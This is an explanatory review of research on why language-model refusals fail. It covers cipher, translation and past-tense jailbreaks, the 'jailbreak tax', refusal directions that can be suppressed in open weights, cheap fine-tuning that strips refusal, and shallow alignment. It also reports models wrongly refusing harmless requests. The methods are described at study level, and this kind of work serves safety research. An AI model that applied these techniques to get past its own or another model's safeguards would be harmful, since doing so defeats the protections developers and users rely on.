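Competing objectives can affect even the kind of plain English requests that safety training covers. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and some requests bring these aims into conflict. A harmful request might include harmless-looking style instructions that leave little room for a refusal. Wei and colleagues checked that the content of such instructions mattered by reversing their meaning. GPT-4 answered 25 percent of the harmful requests with the original instructions and none with the reversed ones.

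### The 2023 experiments

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The first test set was 32 requests from the two companies' own red-teaming. These were demanding because the companies had used such examples to guide safety training. The second set was 317 requests written by GPT-4, all of which both GPT-4 and Claude refused in plain form. The team did not look at the second set until after collecting the data, so it could not tailor the attacks to those requests. The team labelled about 5,500 replies by hand as refusals, on-topic answers or unclear.

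GPT-4 answered 3 percent of the 32 requests in their plain form, and Claude answered none. The best single attack raised these rates to 94 percent for GPT-4 and 84 percent for Claude. On the 317 held-out requests, the best attack reached 93 percent for GPT-4 and 89 percent for Claude. The paper's headline figures are higher, at 100 percent of the first set and over 96 percent overall, because they count a request as answered if any attack worked. That is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

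The strongest attacks were combinations that exploited both failures at once, so their success is weak evidence about coverage alone. A comparison of encoded requests and replies isolates coverage better. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered.

| Encoded part | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Request only | 9% | 0% | 0% |
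| Reply only | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Neither | 3% | 0% | 3% |

Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply. The table barely supports this, since each request accounts for about 3 percentage points and the two models differ on which matters more. Encoding both had a much larger effect than encoding either one alone. The researchers' explanation is that the opening words of a reply influence whether the model goes on to refuse. Missing coverage of encoded requests therefore explains only part of the effect.

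### Scale and safety-capability parity

GPT-3.5 Turbo looks safest in the table only because it could not read the encoding, and 91 percent of its replies to fully encoded requests were unclear. GPT-4, the more capable model, was more vulnerable to encoded requests but resisted other attacks better. One role-play attack, for example, succeeded on 97 percent of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75 percent with GPT-4.

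Wei and colleagues argued that scaling alone would not fix competing objectives or mismatched generalization. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do. For example, the method behind OpenAI's early assistants rewarded good behaviour but also penalized the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version, and a larger model trained in the same way would face the same trade-off. Mismatched generalization could even get worse with scale, because a larger model can read more kinds of input and its refusals may not extend to all of them.

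They therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A less capable filter or a human reviewer may be unable to decode a message. Scale alone doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't follow that safety must fall behind, since a model that can decode a request could also learn to judge it.

### Ciphers, languages and tenses

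In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 unsafe requests from 11 categories, written in several ciphers. With the most effective English cipher, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe replies 23.7 percent of the time and GPT-4 72.1 percent. GPT-4, the stronger model, was less safe largely because it could use the ciphers. In a check of 50 replies per cipher, 94 percent of GPT-4's replies in one classical cipher were sensible, compared with none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

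A test that kept the cipher-themed framing but left all the text in ordinary language complicates this explanation. In the crime category, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 70.9 percent of those English requests, about the same rate as with the most effective real ciphers. Safety training covers plain English best, so the framing must have caused much of the unsafe behavior.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1 percent of the English originals, but it engaged with 79 percent of the requests in at least one of four low-resource languages, which are languages with little text available for training. Zulu had the highest rate of any single language, at 53 percent. The combined rate for four high-resource languages was 11 percent. About two thirds of the replies in Hmong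 and Guarani were unclear, so the attack failed in these languages partly because GPT-4 had trouble understanding them.

The same study repeated Wei and colleagues' encoding attack on a newer version of GPT-4, where it succeeded on 0.2 percent of requests. The requests differed from the earlier ones, but the drop is large enough to suggest that OpenAI had blocked the attack within months, while requests in low-resource languages still got through.

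In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a much smaller change, rewording 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 1 percent to 57 percent with one attempt per request and 88 percent with 20. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the 88 percent fell to 65 percent when a Llama model scored them instead. Questions about the future worked less well, at 61 percent for GPT-4o and 5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

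Targeted training closed this gap but made the model wrongly refuse more harmless requests. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture in which 5 percent of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests. On requests it had not trained on, the attack's success rate fell from 74 percent to zero, while wrong refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose from 3 to 22 percent. When past-tense refusals made up 2 percent of the mixture, wrong refusals rose only to 6 percent, but the attack still worked 24 percent of the time.

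### Newer models and the language gap

Translation alone now achieves little against the best closed models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores models from 0 to 1 for safety on 670 English prompts and on a combined set of 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the combined set, though three scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 to 0.53, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the three languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human annotators, also found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Of the areas it covered, protection against jailbreaks was the weakest.

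Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tried 47 harmful requests in four African languages on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10 percent of the time, with a maximum of 17.4 percent in isiZulu. In 2023, another team had reported 83 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Kiswahili, using the dataset these requests came from. However, English conversations that approached the goal over several turns, with no translation, still succeeded between 52.7 and 83.6 percent of the time.

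Native speakers did better than machine translation in these longer conversations, raising the average success rate from 59.8 to 75.8 percent. Marx and Dunaiski call translation quality the critical factor. But the success rate also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. The human testers could adapt to the model's replies, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

A foreign language can make an attack less effective. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared English and Korean versions of requests about weapons, terrorism and crime on models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The Korean versions drew out less harmful content. Without the jailbreak wording, closed models still produced slightly less harmful content in Korean, but open models produced more. Some of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from jailbreaks that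 worked better in English.

The gap is much wider in some languages and models. *LSR* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55 percent in four West African languages. The drop is large, but the test used only 14 requests, so the exact figures are unreliable. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's vulnerability score rose from 0.18 in English to 0.41 in Yoruba. The older open model Aya 101 seemed safer in Yoruba than in English, but only because it understood little Yoruba.

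The broadest of the 2026 tests covers only small, older models. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) paired 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure. It converted both sets into 18 languages by four methods, including full translation, mixing languages and changing the script, producing 55,440 prompts. With full translation, Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages and more than 70 percent in lower-resource ones. Changing the script had opposite effects in different languages. Llama complied with 99 percent of the requests in romanized Korean, while two other models complied with almost none in Yoruba. The researchers discarded incoherent replies but counted every other non-refusal as a success, so some successes may be useless answers.

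These results support the third premise of the argument less strongly than the 2023 results did. In GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, refusals carried over to other languages almost completely, at least for direct requests in the languages tested. Some of the recent open models that Neuwinger and colleagues studied were just as consistent, and others were not. The weak conclusion still holds, because Marx and Dunaiski's models would have passed a test of translated requests but failed one of longer conversations.

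### Missing coverage, conflicting aims or unrecognized harm

Researchers disagree about why these requests succeed. Besides missing coverage and conflicting aims, a model may fail to recognize that an unusual request is harmful. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, add a lack of robustness, which arises when safety training includes too few examples of a given kind of harmful request. Outsiders have difficulty distinguishing this from missing coverage because developers rarely publish their safety data.

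If coverage is the problem, adding examples of the missing form should fix it, as it did with the past tense. Wrong refusals also rose, which fits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, since many questions about the past are harmless. Yuan and colleagues' plain-language version also suggests conflicting aims, because the model had no unfamiliar code to decode.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested whether models fail to recognize harm in low-resource languages. The three open models they tested, with 7 to 9 billion weights, refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. They used activations from ten high-resource languages to build a harmfulness score, then applied it to the other languages. In most languages, a harmful request had at least an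 85 percent chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, even where the model usually complied. Information about harmfulness was therefore present in the models but often did not lead to a refusal.

Harmful requests in low-resource languages produced a weaker signal overall, so fewer of them reached the level associated with refusal. Artificially strengthening the signal restored many refusals, but not all. Adjusting for the shift required 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, but no retraining, and widened the gap between the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

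Ifebi and colleagues also found readable signs of harm in requests that models went on to answer, but in Yoruba and Zulu those signs almost disappeared in the later layers. Aziz and colleagues could still read them in Yoruba in two of the same models, perhaps because they took their readings from earlier layers. Activations can also contain information that a researcher can extract but that the model itself makes little use of.

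Failure to recognize harm is therefore a plausible explanation for failures in the languages a model knows least well and in ciphers it can barely read. It doesn't explain most of the failures in better-known languages, or the past-tense results for o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. In summaries of its reasoning, o1-preview acknowledged that a request might be harmful, but it often answered anyway because the question was historical. A model that partly recognizes harm but has had little training in refusing requests in a given form would behave much like the ones Aziz and colleagues tested. Poor training coverage is thus the best explanation for the language failures, while conflicting aims better explain why attacks in plain English succeed.

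### The jailbreak tax

Most of these studies measured whether a model complied, not whether its answers were right. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reported that jailbreaks that made models more willing to answer also tended to make them less capable, especially when the request was in an unusual encoding. If so, a high attack success rate may overstate how much of the capability an attacker has recovered.

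Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, devised a way to measure the loss. Experts can disagree about how good a dangerous answer is, so the team made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice biology from WMDP. They did this by instruction or by fine-tuning, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) ÷ original accuracy

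The second accuracy leaves out refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers that got through. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 percent of the school mathematics problems. One attack had a tax of 91 percent, which would leave the model solving about 8 percent. The largest drop in any of the experiments was 92 percent.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied greatly between attacks that succeeded about equally often. It was highest when a second language model repeatedly rewrote the request. A translation attack reduced the model's accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems by more than 40 percent. Fine-tuning the refusals away, or filling the prompt with many example answers, reduced accuracy very little. Larger Llama models, up to 405 billion weights, lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

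The team also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reworded mathematics problems to mention dangerous subjects, so that the model refused most of them, and compared its jailbroken answers with its answers to equally odd but harmless versions. The jailbroken answers were up to 26 percent less accurate. A jailbroken model can therefore respond fluently but fail at a problem it would otherwise solve.

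This is the strongest evidence in this area against the claim that a capability survives refusal training intact, but it counts against only one version of the claim. When Nikolić and colleagues cancelled the instruction to refuse with another instruction, accuracy returned in full without any retraining, so the ability was undamaged in the weights and the loss came from the input route. Their artificial refusals were much lighter than a developer's full safety training, so the experiment doesn't rule out some damage from heavier training. The second premise still holds, but the first needs a qualification, because a capability that is reachable through many forms of input may be much weaker through some of them. For example, a cook who asks for the soup recipe in cipher may get the wrong quantities even though the right ones are in the weights.

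Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to five of Anthropic's Claude models. They used harmless biology and science questions so that they could measure accuracy without overcoming a refusal. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7 percent. Much of the difference arose because the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. Wei and colleagues had predicted this effect of scale.

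Zhu and colleagues disagree with Nikolić and colleagues about whether more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, perhaps because the two groups tested different attacks. A stronger model can decode a cipher more accurately, but it can't restore a detail that another model dropped while rewriting the question. Zhu and colleagues worked at Anthropic and studied only its models, and most of their jailbreaks do not get past the company's current filters. Opus 4.6 lost only 2 percent of its accuracy under an automated attack that does get past them.

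Jailbreaks also impair reasoning more than recall. Across the Claude models, they reduced accuracy by 12 percent on WMDP's biology questions and by 21.8 percent on a set of graduate-level science problems. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by an average of 40 percent. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe, because the losses shrink as models improve and the best attacks already avoid most of them on question-and-answer tests.

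## Refusal as a separable part of the network

Encoded and translated requests test the second premise from outside the model, but researchers can test it more directly when the weights are open. If refusal training leaves a capability largely intact, switching off refusal inside the network should leave the model's answers as good as before.

### Directions in a model's activations

For every token of a request, each layer of a model produces a list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. This list gives a point in a space with that many dimensions, just as two coordinates give a point on a map. A concept corresponds to a direction in this space if points tend to lie further along it when the concept is present. On a map of Europe, for example, towns further north tend to be colder, whatever their longitude. Similarly, requests the model is about to refuse may lie further along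 some direction than requests it will answer, whatever their subject.

Such a pattern is only a correlation. To find out whether the direction affects the output, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Suppressing a direction removes the part of the activations that lies along it, as if every town were moved to the same latitude but kept its longitude. Adding a direction shifts the activations further along it. If suppression stops a model refusing harmful requests and addition makes it refuse harmless ones, the direction has a causal effect on refusal, and researchers call it a refusal direction.

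Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the team suppressed the direction, the models refused far fewer and produced many answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe. The team then added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. One Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

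### What happens to the answers

A model that has stopped refusing may still answer badly, as the jailbreak tax showed. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran standard tests on each model before and after suppressing the direction. The table shows the scores for the largest model in each family. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

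| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Knowledge and mathematics scores changed by at most 1.5 points, far less than under the most damaging jailbreaks. This is further evidence that the jailbreak tax comes from the input route.

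Suppressing refusal consistently lowered TruthfulQA scores. The benchmark's questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse, so a change to refusal could plausibly affect the scores. The intervention was also crude, which caused part of the drop. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with fewer side effects, and suppressing those reduced the loss on TruthfulQA by 40 percent on average. Gemma 2 9B fell from 61.1 to 56.7 instead of 52.8. Some loss remained in every model they tested.

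### Hazardous knowledge and multiple-choice questions

These tests cover general ability, and a model could keep its school mathematics but lose the knowledge that its developer wanted to protect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant evidence from WMDP, the proxy test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the WMDP questions both with the four answer options and as open-ended questions.

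In the open-ended form, Llama refused in about 10 percent of its replies and Qwen in just over 1 percent. Both models refused almost none of the multiple-choice versions, even though any first choice other than A, B, C or D counted as a refusal. Llama picked the right letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open form as on questions it never refused, so it had much of the knowledge that its refusals left out. Suppressing the refusal direction barely changed the probabilities Llama gave to the letters, which suggests that the direction carries little information about the answer.

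To find out why the format matters, the researchers also estimated which token Llama would produce if it stopped at each layer. With open-ended questions that Llama tended to refuse, the probability of an opening such as "I cannot" rose gradually from about layer 11. With multiple-choice questions, Llama settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and no refusal built up. When the questions were multiple-choice, its activations were only about a third as closely aligned with the refusal direction as when they were open-ended.

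The instruction to reply with a single letter was the main reason refusals fell when questions came with answer options. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly with options, this instruction cut the probability of a refusal opening from about 50 to 5 percent, with the options present in both cases. When the researchers switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter, the probability of a refusal opening rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent, so these heads explain only a small part of the effect. In Qwen, refusal did not return.

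The result is therefore well established for only one small model, but it helps explain why a WMDP score reflects what a model knows rather than whether it would refuse to answer.

### More than one direction

Results from Llama-2 were an early sign that one direction doesn't account for all refusals. Arditi and colleagues suppressed the direction in all three sizes of the model and tested them on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without the developer's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The table gives the share of requests that succeeded.

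| Model | With system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |

Unlike Qwen's system prompt, Llama-2's contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that the wording alone didn't explain the difference between the models. A system prompt offers little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone running the model can delete it. Still, the result shows that Llama-2 could often refuse without the direction the researchers had suppressed.

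Wollschläger and colleagues found many refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They describe these directions as forming cones, in which every direction between the edges also controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Larger models seemed to support more dimensions, possibly because their lists of activations are longer, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model and 1,536 in the smallest.

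Two directions at right angles might still be parts of one mechanism, because later layers can mix them. When the researchers suppressed one direction, the signal along another often weakened in later layers. They therefore looked for pairs in which suppressing either direction left the other's strength unchanged at every layer they examined. They found several such directions, and suppressing them together in Gemma 2 2B worked better than suppressing any one of them. Suppressing four or more together also worked better than suppressing the original single direction. Refusal in these models is therefore somewhat redundant, although a person with the weights can suppress several directions, not just one.

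Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, asked whether different reasons for refusing have different directions. Their 11 sets of requests included ones about crime, hate speech and professional advice, as well as questions with missing information and tasks beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to the rest.

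Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. At the strengths reported for Gemma, each of the 11 raised refusals to at least 92 percent on requests the model should refuse and at least 93 percent on requests it should answer. The directions differed mainly in how the resulting refusals were worded. One produced moral objections, another curt statements of confusion, and another reminders that the model is not human. Joad and colleagues traced the common effect to a small core of internal features that all 11 kinds of refusal share. They also found many specialized features that affect style and subject.

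Suppressing directions had less uniform effects. In one test, suppressing a safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. On a pooled test of harmful requests, no direction taken from a single kind of refusal ended more than 14.1 percent of Gemma's refusals, while a direction drawn from a mixture of all 11 kinds ended 81.1 percent. How simple refusal looks therefore depends partly on which examples the researcher uses to find the direction. Still, the result for the mixed direction shows that much of refusal has a common component that a simple intervention can suppress.

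### Judging harm and declining

A refusal direction could represent a judgment that a request is harmful, a decision to decline, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations at two points in the input. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token before the reply, after the formatting markers that follow the request, requests grouped by whether the model refused them, and harmful requests that it answered lay closer to harmless ones.

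To test this causally, the team added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is more informative, because a direction that merely caused refusal should not have produced "Certainly". "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the second result could reflect either an unchanged judgment or a push towards refusing.

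This distinction helps explain the failures in low-resource languages, where Ifebi and colleagues describe the refusal mechanism as intact but untriggered. Jailbreaks can also intervene at different points. *HARC* (2026) compares the effects of three attacks while the model processes the request. A role-play attack weakened the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Automatically reworded requests reversed the harmfulness signal even though they activated the refusal signal, and requests disguised as program code weakened both. In the first two attacks, both signals were strong once the reply had begun, but too late to change it.

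An input can have some of the same effect as suppressing a refusal direction inside the model. Arditi and colleagues found that adding an optimized string of text after a harmful request to Qwen 1.8B drew the most important attention heads away from the request and sharply reduced the refusal signal. They examined only one string and one model. Wollschläger and colleagues later used similar strings to weaken one of their independent directions, and 36 percent of the attacks succeeded.

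Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal, so the signal could be used to filter such requests. A detector built on the signal correctly classified 75 percent of requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically for moderation.

### Safety in the weights

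If refusal also occupied its own part of the weights, a developer could protect that part during later fine-tuning and let the rest change. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a part in five models with up to 7 billion weights. It compared the weight changes from safety training with those from two further rounds of fine-tuning, one on mathematics problems and one on harmful answers.

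The researchers tested whether safety has a separate subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations). They fine-tuned models on a mixture of harmful and mathematical data, and removed the part of each weight change that lay along the main directions of the safety training. If the subspace were separate, this should have reduced harmfulness much more than the gains in mathematics. Harmfulness fell, but the gains in mathematics fell at least in proportion. The main directions of change in harmful fine-tuning also overlapped more with those of mathematics training than with those of the original safety training.

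Ponkshe and colleagues consider these findings compatible with the existence of a refusal direction, although the two seem to conflict. A direction can control refusal in one finished model even if it isn't specific to safety and shifts with further training. They also found that activations for harmful and harmless requests occupy largely overlapping regions. Overlap in the main directions doesn't rule out a consistent difference along a minor one, just as two crowds can fill most of the same square while one stands slightly further north on average.

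For the second premise, the result rules out one account of refusal, in which it is a detachable module with its own weights. Refusal is separable here in the sense that an intervention can change it while leaving most answers unchanged, but the abilities to refuse and to answer need not be stored in different places. The study covered only linear structure, so a more complicated boundary in the weights remains possible.

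### Three ways of training a model to refuse

The chat models in these studies came from different developers, who used different data and methods. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did their own refusal training on three pretrained models. They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples that reason about safety before answering, and preference tuning. The table gives the success rate of attacks on two test sets, followed by the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model wrongly refused.

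| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
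| Qwen3-8B, supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

In all three models, reasoning examples also produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods. In Llama and Qwen, the signal along this direction grew gradually through the layers, whereas with the other methods the signal peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

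Nguyen and colleagues set three requirements for safe refusal: it should not depend on a few components, strengthening it should not reduce the model's capability, and small local edits should correct it. None of the combinations met all three. In Gemma, supervised and preference training spread refusal fairly evenly over many components, but both versions refused about a third of the harmless requests. The even spread also made refusal hard to correct, because changing one attention head had little useful effect. The reasoning version of Gemma rarely refused harmless requests, and the researchers could make it safer by adding its refusal direction in the right layers. However, it needed more computation per answer and remained vulnerable to WildJailbreak.

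Llama behaved differently from the models that Arditi and colleagues tested. When more of the refusal direction was added to the version with ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy on 200 MMLU questions fell from 35.5 percent to zero. The researchers who ran this test attribute the drop to an overlap between safety and general ability. But guessing would have scored about 25 percent, so a score of zero shows that the model had stopped giving usable answers, not that it had lost the knowledge. Adding a large amount of any direction can push activations far outside their normal range. Suppressing a direction disturbs the model less, so it is a better test of whether the model can still answer when refusal is removed.

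The three requirements may also be easier to reconcile than these results suggest. Nine small models can't establish a general trade-off, and the preference method used different training prompts from the other two, so its results may partly reflect the data. Still, the experiments give a reason not to treat refusal as one fixed mechanism, since developers can change how separable it is, perhaps substantially, through their choice of training.

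### Other dispositions and larger models

Refusal is an unusually easy disposition to isolate. It is often a yes-or-no decision that the model makes near the start of a reply and expresses in stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues could count many refusals by searching for wording such as "I'm sorry". Honesty, or care in giving medical advice, involves choices throughout an answer and depends on what the model knows about the subject. These dispositions may use the same computations that produce the answer, in which case removing them would damage the answer too. The drop on TruthfulQA weakly suggests this. The experiments therefore support the second premise for refusal, but cannot support it for safety training as a whole.

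The effect of scale is also uncertain. The largest model in these studies had 72 billion weights and dates from the first half of 2024 or earlier, and most of the later work used models with fewer than 15 billion. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models above 70 billion weights, which may have more redundant mechanisms, and this could make refusal harder to suppress. Training that acts on the activations, such as circuit breaking or latent adversarial training, could have the same effect. *HARC* proposes another such method, which ties the harmfulness and refusal signals together so that an attack cannot easily suppress one alone.

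Open-weight models with refusal removed already circulate. Outsiders can't check whether refusal has the same structure in the best closed models, because they can't see those models' activations. The developers of closed models can test this by suppressing refusal in a private copy and measuring how well it answers questions that the public version declines.

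## How little further training removes refusal

Suppressing a refusal direction requires changing the model's internal activations while it runs. Fine-tuning requires only some examples and a way to train on them, which several companies sell as a service for their closed models. Researchers have known since 2023 that very little fine-tuning can undo refusal training.

### The first experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on several kinds of data. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies prohibit. None of the harmful training examples appeared in this test. GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of replies that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

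| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples encouraging obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's ordinary service. Fine-tuning Llama on them took five updates to the weights. The examples encouraging obedience contained nothing toxic. The rates in that row are the highest of several runs.

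Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of thousands of examples each, which developers use to make models more helpful. Training on either one weakened refusal less than training on ten harmful examples did, but developers can weaken refusal this way without intending to. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that customizes a model as a tutor for high school students and doesn't notice that it has become less safe. The models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or training for helpfulness may have worked against it. The effect varied by type of request, and refusal was consistently among the weaker for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

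Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that a much larger model was no better protected. They fine-tuned it on a single graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the fine-tuned one refused 5. It also refused only about 12 of 103 questions on copyright, a subject the training examples had left out. Its MMLU score went from 62 to 63 percent. The researchers kept the weights and the dataset private.

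The price soon fell further. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing refusal from Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes of computing and cost under $2.50, while the 8-billion-weight version cost under 50 cents. The paper estimates that the same job took hundreds of hours of computing in 2022. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports the same weakness in closed models with a fine-tuning service, naming GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku.

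### Shallow alignment

Why would so much safety training come undone so quickly? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, propose that the training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply | request) = P(first token | request) × P(remaining tokens | request, first token)

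Safety training can push the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor, the probability that the model begins a harmful reply. In the extreme case, that probability is 0, but the probability that the model completes a harmful reply once it has begun is still 1. If something else then supplies the first token, the model completes the reply as readily as it did before safety training.

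Ordinary training methods allow this shortcut. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, because it is unnatural to begin a dangerous answer and refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the later part of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it.

To test whether the shortcut would work, the researchers began the replies of pretrained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B models, which had no refusal training, with the opening words of a refusal. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. The models had learned from pretraining alone how a text that opens with an apology usually continues.

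That result shows only that a developer could make a model look safe by changing the opening words of its answers. To test whether developers' training does this, the team compared the chat version of each model with its pretrained version, token by token, on the same harmful answers. The two versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens and much more similar ones to the rest. Later training by the same team pushed the versions apart at those later tokens, so the similarity was not inevitable, even if harmful text earlier in an answer makes its continuation likely.

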